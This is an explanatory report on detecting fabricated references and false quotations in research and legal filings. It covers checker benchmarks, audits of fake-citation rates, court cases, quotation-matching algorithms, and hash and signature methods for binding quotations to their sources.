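The *CiteAudit* benchmark, first released in February 2026, measures false alarms better because it includes thousands of genuine references. Its first test set contains 3,586 genuine references from bibliographic databases and 2,500 fakes that the researchers made by altering titles, authors, venues, years or identifiers. The second contains 2,889 genuine and 467 faulty references from actual manuscripts. The faulty ones include real papers cited with wrong details as well as papers that do not exist.

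The researchers also built their own checker. It extracts the references from a PDF and compares them with references it has already verified. If it finds no match for a reference, it searches the web, then Google Scholar and publishers' pages if necessary. A language model checks whether the reference's fields agree with the search results. The table compares this checker with GPTZero, a commercial tool, and three general-purpose models.

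| Checker | Catch rate, actual manuscripts | False alarm rate, actual manuscripts | False alarm rate, clean references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own | 95.1% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% | 93.8% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the clean references but flagged almost half of the genuine references from manuscripts as fake. Good results on clean data are therefore a poor guide to how a checker will handle a real bibliography, with its abbreviations, missing fields and odd formatting. The researchers argue that their artificial test set is realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both sets, but this comparison omits the genuine references, on which GPTZero's false alarm rate nearly tripled.

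The general-purpose models did poorly partly because they did not reliably search when told to. They are also at least a generation old now. CiteAudit's own checker did best by a wide margin, though the team that built it also labelled the test data. It still wrongly flagged 149 genuine references while catching 444 faulty ones, so about one flag in four was mistaken.

Newer models may do better, but the evidence is limited. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) reports an October 2026 pilot with 100 references from student dissertations. Ali and Elawady planted 10 nonexistent works and 10 real works with corrupted details, then gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 written instructions for checking the list. Claude caught all 10 nonexistent works, and Gemini caught 9, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. Claude also caught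 "several" of the corrupted references.

Ten fakes are too few to establish a catch rate. A checker that catches only 75 percent of fakes would still catch all ten in about 6 percent of such tests. Ali and Elawady also give no false alarm rate for the other 80 references, so the pilot doesn't show whether the models avoided false alarms, the main weakness of the earlier models.

In a larger test, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, ran their checker on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partly matching and 6 as verified. Some fakes get through because their titles tend to be believable, but the listed authors reveal the fabrication. On a scale of 0 to 100, average similarity to the closest real paper was 62 for titles and 8 for authors.

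All six fakes that passed had titles almost identical to real ones. For two of them, the checker failed to extract any authors and used the title score instead, as it did for any missing field, so a fake with a perfectly matching title could score 100. The formula also gave the title more than twice the weight of the authors, although the authors were the better clue. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving the authors more weight than the title, or refusing to verify any reference whose authors do not match.

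### How common fabricated references are in published research

The largest audit, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues, covers biomedicine. It appeared in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026 as a letter, "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers". They used an automated system to check papers that appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. One paper had 18 fakes among its 30 references.

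That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the rate rose quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained fabricated references in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. But the audit could not determine the cause, and Practical Neurology lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes.

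The true rate could be higher. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, and its validation measured how many of the flagged references were fake but not how many fakes the system missed.

Rates in computer science are higher still. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the language-processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They extracted about 742,000 references and selected those that seemed to cite a paper from these conferences or a preprint on arXiv. A program searched for the titles and listed every reference without a close enough match. The researchers then checked the list by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fake in each paper. The figures for NeurIPS come from a scan by GPTZero, whose staff confirmed each fake by hand.

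| Literature | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.04% |
| Biomedicine, 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.2% |
| Biomedicine, early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 0.4% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 20 of 7,236 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 275 of 10,606 | 2.6% |
| EMNLP alone, 2025 | 154 of 4,167 | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 53 of 4,841 | 1.1% |

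The fields are not strictly comparable. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if they found no matching paper, or found a similar one but at least two key details were wrong, so some of the references they counted may be badly garbled citations of real work. They also searched only for certain kinds of references, which lowers the count. The rise within each field is more reliable than the gap between fields, because each team used one method throughout.

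Ali and Elawady cite a report that GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. The flagged references only needed a manual check, so 9,000 is not a count of confirmed fabrications.

### Why one flag should not mean rejection

A false alarm rate that looks small for one reference becomes large over a whole bibliography. Suppose that a checker wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine references and that a paper has 40 references, all of them genuine. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

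1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

A journal that automatically rejected every flagged paper would turn away about 55 percent of honest authors. If the checker wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of genuine references, as CiteAudit's did on actual manuscripts, the journal would turn away 88 percent. To limit that share to 5 percent, the checker could wrongly flag only about one genuine reference in 780.

Because fabricated references are still rare, nearly all the rejected papers would contain none. With one affected paper in 277, the 2 percent checker would flag about 153 unaffected papers for every affected one, even if it caught every fake. At EMNLP's higher rate of 3.7 percent affected papers, the ratio would be about 14 to 1.

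Errors are not really independent. A historian who cites old books and regional journals will probably get many false flags, and a chemist who cites only recent articles with DOIs may get none. This clustering would bring the overall share of flagged papers below 55 percent, but the same groups of authors would repeatedly face accusations.

Sakai and colleagues' program flagged only 0.55 percent of all references, but these were spread over 2,950 papers, or 16.5 percent of the total. Manual checking confirmed a fake reference in 295 of those papers. The other 90 percent had no confirmed fake, and many of the flags came from errors in reading the PDF or splitting up the reference.

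The number of flags in a paper is more informative. A confirmed fake appeared in 5.45 percent of papers with one flagged reference, 40.7 percent of those with three, 60.7 percent of those with four and 100 percent of those with nine or more. This rise is expected because, under the 2 percent assumption, fewer than 1 percent of papers with 40 genuine references would get four or more flags.

Rejecting only papers with at least four flags would still be a poor rule. In the conference data, it would have missed 236 of the 295 affected papers, or 80 percent, and 18 of the 77 papers it would have rejected had no confirmed fakes. A person has to check the flagged references, and the count is best used to decide which papers to check first. Ali and Elawady also recommend manual review over automatic rejection. Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties even for confirmed fakes, since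 an author may have copied the reference from a faulty catalogue.

### How an invented source passes the check

When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, he attached to his ruling a copy of one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, watermarked "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis still added the full text of the fake opinion along with the ruling, and linked the citations inside it. For a few days, someone searching either service for a sentence from *Varghese* could have found it.

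Both companies then removed the text, added disclaimers and put the opinion back as an image, which people can read but an ordinary text search cannot find. This seems to have worked. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to describe the danger of invented cases.

Fake citations still appear in legal databases, because judges who discuss them usually have to name them. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 such decisions and Westlaw on 797. The fake citations stay in the text without links, but both services have occasionally linked one to the real case at the cited address. A checker that treats a working link as confirmation would pass the fake. Lexis is introducing a system to prevent such links. A loose search by name could also pass the fake *Varghese* case, because there is a real 2008 decision called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical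 Holdings*.

The error can also start in the research service, as seems to have happened with the Bloomberg Law citation in *Gharavi v. Google*. Charlotin does not explain how the invented case got into the service, but a check would have had to use a source other than that service to catch it.

Scholarly catalogues have the same weakness. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", supposedly published at ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, and the researchers could find nothing similar by the listed authors. Google Scholar creates some entries from reference lists alone, which is probably how this one arose. The entry makes the fake paper look real to other authors, and at least two published papers have cited it.

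More such entries are likely, because few publishers correct the fabricated references they have printed. At the time of the biomedical audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise responded to 98.4 percent of the affected papers, and other papers were already citing some of the fabricated works. Catalogue errors can also make a real work look fake. Semantic Scholar cut off the title of one real preprint after "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", so authors who copied the entry cited a title that did not match the original.

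Searching several catalogues, as Neralla and colleagues suggest, helps if the catalogues did not copy the entry from one another. It is safer to require the document itself, either the article from the publisher's or conference's own site or the opinion from the court that issued it. That would have exposed the Google Scholar entry, which had no paper behind it. However, obtaining documents can cost money. PACER, the official system for American federal court records, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal services can charge up to $100 for a single query.

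## Matching the quotation against the source text

Once a checker has the cited document, it can search the text for the quoted words. The search needs no language model and always gives the same result for the same input. It takes 5 to 10 milliseconds per citation, according to Vaquill's *How to Verify an AI's Citations in Code, Not With Another Model*, a guide to the company's checks on AI answers. Most of the difficulty is in preparing the text, because PDFs and web pages contain characters that weren't in the author's text, and honest writers shorten and adapt what they quote.

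### The steps of a quotation match

1. Extract each quotation together with its source. Most quotations have quotation marks around them, but long ones may only be indented. Quotation marks also enclose titles and nicknames, which need no check.
2. Get the full text of that source. If there is none, report "not checked" rather than "not found".
3. Normalise both texts, removing differences that come from typesetting or file conversion.
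4. Split the quotation into fragments at ellipses and square brackets.
5. Search the source for the fragments, which must appear exactly and in sequence.
6. If that fails, find the most similar passage and show how it differs from the quotation.

In outline, the program looks like this:

```
for each (quotation, source) in document:
    text = full_text(source)
    if text is missing:
        report "not checked"
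        continue
    text = normalise(text)
    position = 0
    exact = true
    for each fragment of quotation:
        start = find normalise(fragment) in text, from position on
        if start is nowhere:
            exact = false
            break
        position = start + length of normalised fragment
    if exact:
        report "found", with any words cut between fragments
    else:
        passage = most similar passage in text
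        if similarity(quotation, passage) >= 0.80:
            report "altered", with the differences
        else:
            report "not found"
```

Each search starts where the last fragment ended, so the fragments have to follow the order of the source. This doesn't stop a misleading cut. The spliced sentence about nurses on night shifts passes because both halves occur in that order in the imaginary article. The program therefore has to print the missing words, "in the morning test, but the difference had disappeared", for a person to read. It also needs a limit on the length of a cut, or a writer could join fragments from pages 3 and 40 into a sentence the author never wrote.

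Square brackets mark a letter or word that the writer has changed or added, as in "[T]he parties' dispute". Splitting the quotation at the brackets leaves "he parties' dispute", which the search still finds inside "the parties' dispute". The search doesn't check the text inside the brackets, so a writer could reverse the meaning of a sentence by inserting "[not]". The report should therefore show bracketed words too.

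A search without the splitting step would reject many legitimate quotations. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions about Canadian federal statutes and quote the provisions it relied on. The model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. Lawyers quote statutes this way too, so the researchers accepted quotations whose fragments all appear in the statute. They also trained a small model on the data and tested it with the statute supplied. Of its 344 quotations, 68.9 percent matched as continuous text, and 80.2 percent matched once the researchers allowed for cuts and formatting. So more than a third of the quotations that a plain search would have flagged were traceable to the statute.

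The rules for fragments can also be too lenient. *Verifiable by Construction* requires fragments to appear in order but ignores any shorter than ten characters, so a "not" alone between two ellipses would go unchecked.

### Removing what the typesetter added

Normalising has to deal with more than curly quotation marks. An early LexisNexis copy of *Noland v. Land* (2025), a California Court of Appeal decision about false quotations, has most of the usual problems.

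| Text in the copy | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "has not 2 personally read" | Page number in mid-sentence | Delete numbers that stand alone on a line |
| "the propositions [*32] for which" | Page mark of the online edition | Delete marks of this form |
| "Code of Civil Procedure 2 section" | Footnote number | Delete footnote numbers while they are still superscript |
| "any other source-that" | Dash turned into a hyphen | Treat all dashes and hyphens alike, and ignore spaces around them |
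| "employment-" and "related" on separate lines | Line break after a genuine hyphen | Join the lines and ignore hyphens in both texts |

James Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, accurately quotes the opinion's best-known sentence in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (2025). An exact search for his quotation in this copy would fail because the page number 2 falls in the middle of the sentence and his newspaper prints dashes differently. Another of his quotations omits the comma from the court's "believed, and become", probably because of the newspaper's rules on commas. Because a comma can change the meaning of a statute or contract, it is safer for a checker to report that only the punctuation differs than to ignore punctuation.

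The program should remove stray page numbers before it joins the lines, because afterward it can't easily distinguish them from numbers in the text, such as the 2 in "a 2 percent commission", a phrase in the same opinion.

Computers can also store identical-looking characters under different codes. An accented letter may be one character or two, and some PDFs store "fi" as a single symbol. Vaquill first converts both texts to a standard Unicode form called NFKC, which merges most such variants. It then unifies quotation marks, dashes and spaces, and lowercases everything. NFKC also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so 10² becomes 102 and a footnote number becomes part of the text. Vaquill's rule is to undo the typesetter's changes but leave the author's words alone. Treating "terminated" and "terminate" as the same word, as some search engines do, would let a checker approve quotations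 that don't appear in the source.

Poor normalising can cause many false alarms. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a search for 5,427,588 quotations that a model had taken from descriptions of plants and animals. The search found 90.12 percent of them. Some of the others failed because the software put a backslash before every quotation mark in the source, so a quotation containing one could not match. One of the 39 data fields accounted for 37 percent of the failures but less than 5 percent of the quotations. Some of the 536,231 failures may be invented quotations, but the backslash error means that not all of them are.

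How much normalising helps depends on which model wrote the quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, all of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotations from clinical guidelines matched the source character for character. Only 44.8 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's did, and another 23.9 percent matched after normalising.

### Why a similarity threshold is not enough

Many tools accept a quotation that is close enough to the source, so that scanning errors don't cause false alarms. A common measure of closeness counts the single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition to detect hallucinations, uses this formula with a threshold of 0.9:

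similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

Suppose the article by Okafor and Lind contains this sentence, which is exactly 200 characters long:

"The nurses who worked rotating night shifts did not recall fewer words than the day staff once they had slept at home for two whole nights, and the same was true of the older nurses in both hospitals."

A false quotation leaves out the word "not" and the space before it, four characters of a 200-character passage. Its similarity to the source is 1 − 4/200, or 98 percent, so a 95 percent threshold would accept it even though it reverses the finding. The table compares it with two accurate quotations checked against poor copies of the article.

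| Quotation | Edits | Similarity | Exact search | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" left out | 4 | 98.0% | Fails | Passes |
| Accurate, but the scan has "horne" for "home" | 2 | 99.0% | Fails | Passes |
| Accurate, but the page heading "412 OKAFOR AND LIND" interrupts the sentence in the copy | 20 | 90.9% | Fails | Fails |

No threshold accepts the two accurate quotations and rejects the false one. An exact search rejects all three, so it catches the reversal but also raises two false alarms.

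Harmless differences can produce much lower scores still. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a journalist's trial of a tool that checks case names. The tool compared a name containing "U.S. Dep't of Justice" with one containing "United States Department of Justice", gave them a similarity of 71.7 percent, and marked a valid citation as invalid.

Thresholds vary widely. *ChemQuests* (2025), a set of chemistry questions and answers, tries an exact search first and then accepts a similarity above 80 percent. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) allows 15 percent of a quotation's words to change, up to ten words, so five could change in the false quotation about the nurses. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges how new a paper's ideas are, accepts a quotation with a confidence score above 0.6. Such settings may be adequate for building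 a dataset, where some errors do little harm, but they are unsafe for checking a court filing.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) measured the effect of the threshold on 115 references, though it compared titles rather than quotations. At 80 percent, the matcher accepted 24 invented references and rejected 1 genuine one. At 90 percent, it accepted 8 and rejected 3. Raising the threshold to 95 percent left the total number of errors unchanged, but more of them were false alarms, with about 18 percent of genuine references rejected. The best setting therefore depends on which error is worse. The choice is harder for quotations because a single short word can reverse the meaning.

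Approximate matching is more useful for finding a quoted passage than for confirming that the quotation is accurate, because a one-character change can alter the meaning. Vaquill gives the example of a 12 million cap that became 1.2 million. *TimeStampEval* (2025) uses approximate matching to find where a quotation might occur in a transcript, then sends a short list of candidates to a language model for the final decision. A quotation checker can show the nearest passage, mark every changed word, and prioritize changes to negatives, numbers and words like "may" and "must".

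### Twenty-one false quotations in one brief

In *Noland*, Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent in Los Angeles, sued over unpaid wages and commissions and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief on appeal that contained 23 quotations from cases, and the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of them were fabricated. Most of the cases he attributed them to exist, so checking only that each case exists would have missed most of the false quotations. The reply brief contained many more.

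| Case cited | What Mostafavi's brief did | What the court found | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schimmel v. Levin* | Quoted two sentences about repeated motions for summary judgment | The words are in no case the court knows of, and *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment | Quotation match |
| *Regency Health Services v. Superior Court* | Quoted a sentence about when to postpone a hearing or trial | The words are not in the opinion, which does not discuss the subject | Quotation match |
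| *Heckert v. MacDonald* | Quoted the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" | Neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in the opinion | Quotation match, if it includes short phrases |
| *Goldstine v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co.* | Cited the case for penalties over false claims of hardship | The case appears to be invented | Existence check |
| *Peake v. Underwood* | Said, without quoting, that the case calls a second dispositive motion without new facts frivolous | The opinion does not address such motions | Reading the opinion |

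Three of the five would have failed a search of the cited opinion. Anyone who opened *Schimmel* and *Regency* to look for the missing words would probably have noticed that the brief also misdescribed those opinions. The brief quotes nothing from *Peake*, so a program that checks only quotations would skip it.

Mostafavi told the court that he had written the first drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. Mixon names the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok, and argues that they could not detect fabrication. The opinion does not include what the platforms reported or whether they could search case law, so we can't tell from this case how good they were at catching errors. The court ordered Mostafavi to pay it $10,000 but awarded no fees to the other side, which had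 not noticed the false quotations either.

The *Noland* opinion contains the false *Schimmel* quotation in full, because the judges reproduced it to explain the error. A tool that searches a whole database of opinions would find the words there and might mark them as genuine. The tool must therefore search only the source the writer cited. The same precaution would have helped when Westlaw and Lexis briefly held the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion. According to UNC Law Library, Lexis also plans to label the hallucinations in such decisions by type, including invented quotations attributed to real cases.

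### What an exact match leaves open

A quotation can match the source text exactly and still be attributed to the wrong speaker. Mixon credits the *Noland* court with observing that "hallucinated cases look like real cases". The words are in the opinion, but the judges were quoting a federal court in Mississippi. This misattribution is harmless because the judges evidently agreed. But the opinion also quotes Mostafavi's claim that his "substantive legal authorities remain sound", which the judges rejected. A later brief could present that claim as the court's view and still pass the matching check.

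Dissents cause the same problem because they are usually published together with the majority opinion. Verma describes a citation whose wrong page number pointed to a dissent on a different question. A model nevertheless wrote that the page "emphasizes" the cited rule. Searching only the cited page would have caught this, since the quoted words were not on it. If a writer quotes a dissent as the majority opinion and gives the right page, the match succeeds, and the error is visible only if the text marks where the dissent begins.

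The words just outside a quotation can change its meaning. *Noland* relies on an earlier California decision, *Le Francois v. Goel*, about a statute that bars a party from repeating a motion without new facts or law. The judges in *Le Francois* added that the statute does not limit a court's own power to reconsider. A brief could quote the first point word for word, omit the second and mislead its reader about the issue in *Noland*. Printing the sentences before and after each match would make such an omission easier to notice.

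A match on a very short phrase is weak evidence. One of the federal briefs that Liu and colleagues collected quotes the words "raise an inference", which lawyers use so often that they could appear in an opinion by chance. Short quotations still need checking, since the false *Heckert* quotation had only three words. The report could give the length of each match so that readers know how much weight to put on it.

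A genuine quotation can also support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The guideline text it quoted gives the dose and the purpose but not when to start. The quotation matches the source, so only a check of whether it supports the claim would show that the starting time is unsupported.

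### Which version of the text to search

The same sentence can have different page numbers in different editions. Liu and colleagues cite page 445 of the official reports for a passage in *Noland* about fake opinions. In the early LexisNexis copy, the passage is on page 25 of the court's typescript and page 31 of the online edition. A search limited to the cited page would fail if it used the wrong edition. According to a notice on the LexisNexis copy, it is the first text available from the court, and the publisher's editors have not reviewed it. Courts can also correct an opinion between release and final publication, so an honest quotation from the early text may not match the final version.

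Researchers often revise a preprint before a journal publishes it, so a checker should try every version of a paper it can find and report which one matched. If a quotation appears only in the preprint but the reference names the journal, the quotation is genuine and only the reference needs correcting.

Sometimes the checker can't get the full text. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs, and CourtListener had no record of about 10 percent of them. Of the opinions that their AI agents retrieved, 19.9 percent had no usable text or no page numbers. For research papers, a tool may have only the abstract. *OpenNovelty* uses the abstract when necessary and records that it did so. This record is important because a quotation from the body of a paper would fail a check against the abstract alone.

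Clearbrief, a writing tool for lawyers, asks users to upload PDFs of cases that it can't display because they belong to Westlaw or another service, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). This gets around the paywall, but the result depends on whether the uploaded copy is authentic.

Web pages can change without notice, and some load their text only when a browser runs the page's code, so a program that downloads the raw page finds no text to search. Jay Lee, a pharmacist who builds data tools, recommends in *Stop AI from Fabricating Research Citations* that the checker open such pages in an automated browser and keep a copy of what it read.

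### Commercial checkers and AI agents

Software for checking legal quotations is older than ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters launched Quotation Analysis for Westlaw in April 2020 (Thomson Reuters, 2020). The tool marks omissions, additions and other changes against the original, much as a word processor tracks edits, according to the company's *Quick Check brings more AI firepower to your workflow*. The company says the average brief contains 25 quotations. PDFs are limited to 30 megabytes, or about 120 pages, according to the company's *Use Quick Check*. Most briefs should fit, but the longest that Liu and colleagues collected had 193 pages.

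Clearbrief also checks quotations, as does RealityCheck from the legal software company BriefCatch. RealityCheck uses AI models to check whether a quotation appears in the opinion, according to IT Brief Australia. A text search could do this too, and would catch small changes that a model may miss.

There seem to be no independent tests of how accurately these products check quotations. Nicole Black, who writes on legal technology for the ABA Journal, describes seven citation checkers in *Fighting Hallucinations* but gives no accuracy figures. BriefCatch reported success on the brief from *Fletcher v. Experian*, and the software company Filevine describes its own tool's review of court filings in *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS*. A vendor's test on filings it selected is weak evidence of how often its tool catches errors, and a single brief is too little to establish how often a tool raises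 false alarms.

The closest independent evidence concerns general AI models. To test AI agents on appeal briefs, Liu and colleagues made false quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. For example, they changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions".

| AI agent | False quotations caught | Precision across all error types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.2% | 40.8% |
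| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 42.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 caught nearly all the false quotations, but most of the passages it flagged across the whole test were not among the known errors. The precision figures cover every kind of error, so they don't show how often the agents wrongly flagged a quotation. Several of these models are also more than a year old.

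An exact search would catch all these substitutions if the quotation were extracted correctly and compared with the right opinion. The agents often failed at the steps around the search. In the error types that the researchers examined, over a third of GPT-5's misses occurred because it reached the 30-step limit before verifying the citation. It would be sensible to have a model find the quotations and their sources, and ordinary code compare the words.

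The agents found misquotations among the human errors in these pre-ChatGPT briefs. One brief misquoted a Supreme Court opinion's phrase "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". A failed match therefore shows that the quotation differs from the source, but not that AI wrote it.

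## Binding a quotation to its source with hashes and signatures

A quotation match shows only that the words were in the copy the checker searched, and someone who repeats the search a year later may have a different copy. For example, two web archives hold different versions of a US Government Publishing Office help page about quoting from its documents. One version has a question about quoting "a digitally signed and certified PDF document", which the other words as "an authenticated document". The answer is the same in both. A writer who accurately quoted the question from one version would seem to have made it up if a checker ran an exact search on the other.

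A hash-bound quotation avoids this by recording which text the writer used. If the source consists of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the record could look like this:

```
quotation:  brown fox jumps
position:   characters 11 to 25
source:     SHA-256
            d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f
            8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592
retrieved:  3 December 2026, publisher's website
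```

A reader checks the record in three steps:

1. Get a copy of the source from the publisher, an archive or the writer.
2. Compute the hash of the copy and compare it with the recorded hash.
3. Read characters 11 to 25 and compare them with the quotation.

Suppose someone later changes "the" to "tha" in the source. The words "brown fox jumps" are still in the same place, so a plain quotation match would not detect the edit. But the hash now begins with 77125ec2, so step 2 fails. If the source is unchanged but someone changes the quotation to "brown fox leaps", step 2 succeeds and step 3 fails.

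Fixing the version matters most for documents that people revise. Lemma's *RAG Source Attestation*, a sales page from a company that makes such records, gives the example of an AI system that reviews a contract and cites section C of a firm's internal guideline. Six months later, the firm has revised the guideline and rebuilt the AI's search index. Nobody can tell from the old answer whether the paragraph now in the index is the one the AI used. A recorded hash would settle this if the firm had kept the old guideline. A hash can only confirm an existing copy, so the record is useless if every copy has disappeared.

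The writer also has to decide what to hash. Some publishers stamp each downloaded PDF with the date or the name of the reader's library, so two people can have the same article in files with different hashes. Hashing the extracted text after normalisation avoids this. The record then has to name the extraction software and the normalisation rules, because two programs may extract slightly different text from the same PDF.

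### Who vouches for the hash

If the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had hashed their fake opinions and quoted from them, the quotations would have passed all three steps of the check. Evidence that an opinion is real therefore has to come from someone other than the filer. The table lists four independent sources of such evidence and how an invented opinion could still get past each one.

| Source of evidence | What it proves | How an invented opinion could pass |
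|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp | The document existed by a certain time | The filer gets a timestamp for the fake |
| Web archive | A web address served this text at a certain time | The filer posts the fake online and has it archived |
| Official signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed this text | A forger steals the key or breaks the signature scheme |
| Notarised web session | A particular website sent this text | The filer controls the website or colludes with the notary |

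RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to get a trusted timestamp for a document. The writer sends the document's hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. Anyone with the document can later recompute the hash and check the authority's signature. The authority receives only the hash, so it can't check what the document is. A timestamp is still useful when the order of events matters. If a judge questions a quotation in June, a timestamp from March shows that the writer did not create the source in response. European Union law presumes that timestamps from approved providers are accurate. Software companies routinely timestamp the programs they sign, but lawyers and researchers don't seem to routinely timestamp the sources they quote.

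**Web archives.** An archive fetches the page itself, so the writer can't alter the copy on the way. The address of the archived copy usually includes the capture time. Most archives don't sign their copies, so a reader has to trust the archive's staff and records, and American courts have often wanted testimony from the archive before accepting a copy as evidence. Even so, web archives are the most widely used of the four methods. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is open to everyone, and Perma.cc, run by Harvard Law School's library, preserves web pages that law journals and courts cite. Archives often have no copies of paywalled pages, which rules out many journal articles and the commercial legal databases.

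**Officially signed texts.** GPO publishes federal laws and other government documents on the govinfo website. Under GPO's policy, the PDFs carry the Superintendent of Documents' digital signature and an image of GPO's seal. In an older guide, GPO explains that Adobe Reader accepted the Superintendent's certificate, and showed a blue ribbon above the document, because GeoTrust had issued the certificate and Adobe vouched for GeoTrust. GPO compares this chain of trust to a driver's licence, which people accept because the State of Iowa stands behind the transport department that issued it.

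Readers should look for the software's confirmation rather than the seal, which is only a picture that a forger could paste onto any document. GPO warns that saving an annotated copy under a new name removes the signature but leaves the seal.

State law is less consistent. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011) is a model law that states can choose to adopt. A state that adopts it must preserve its official electronic legal texts, keep them open to the public, and provide a way to confirm that they are unaltered. Courts then presume that an authenticated text is accurate, and the presumption carries over to other states that have adopted the Act. Each state can pick its own authentication method, which Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls an "outcomes-based approach". Adopting the Act therefore doesn't guarantee a digital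 signature.

Adoption has been slow but continues. Colorado and California enacted the Act in 2012 and Arizona in 2016. The Arkansas Code's version, the *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026, and the Montana Legislature's *An Act Adopting the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* is also recent. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The American Association of Law Libraries' table *UELMA Enactments* lists California's setup cost as $135,000 to $165,000 and its running costs as $40,000 to $70,000 a year. Colorado's figure is $198,912, and Arizona expected no fiscal impact.

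The bigger limitation for catching fabricated citations is that Arizona, California and Colorado don't apply the Act to court opinions, which lawyers and chatbots invent far more often than statutes. All three states apply it to their constitutions and statutes, and Colorado also applies it to agency rules.

**Notarised web sessions.** When a browser opens a secure web page, the site's certificate identifies the server, and the browser and server agree on secret keys to protect their messages. Because the browser has the same keys as the server, its user could fabricate a genuine-looking record of the session. TLSNotary, an open-source project, prevents this by giving a third party, the notary, a share of the browser's keys. The notary releases its share only after the user has committed to the server's exact reply, and then signs the commitment without seeing the text. The user can later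 reveal one passage of the page and hide the rest.

This could help with paywalls, because a lawyer could prove to a judge who has no subscription what Westlaw displayed. It would not have helped while Westlaw held the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion, since the notary would have correctly confirmed that Westlaw sent it. TLSNotary's developers have mostly promoted it for facts from personal accounts, such as a bank balance, and it seems to have had little or no use in legal or scholarly citation.

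### A signature that covers excerpts

An official signature covers the whole file. Readers can copy text out of a signed PDF, but GPO notes that the signature "will not be transferred with the text". Anyone checking the copied passage has to go back to the PDF.

Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues (2022), in *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes*, describe a signature that does extend to excerpts. Once a publisher has signed a text, anyone can derive a valid signature for a quotation from it, without the publisher's private key or any contact with the publisher. Michael Kreutzer and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2019. Boyar and colleagues added a definition of security, a proof that the scheme meets it, and exact costs. The scheme has four algorithms:

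- Key generation: the publisher creates a private key and a public key, usually once.
- Signing: the publisher uses the private key to sign the full text.
- Quoting: anyone with the text and its signature derives a signature for an excerpt.
- Verifying: a reader checks the excerpt with its signature and the publisher's public key, without needing the full text.

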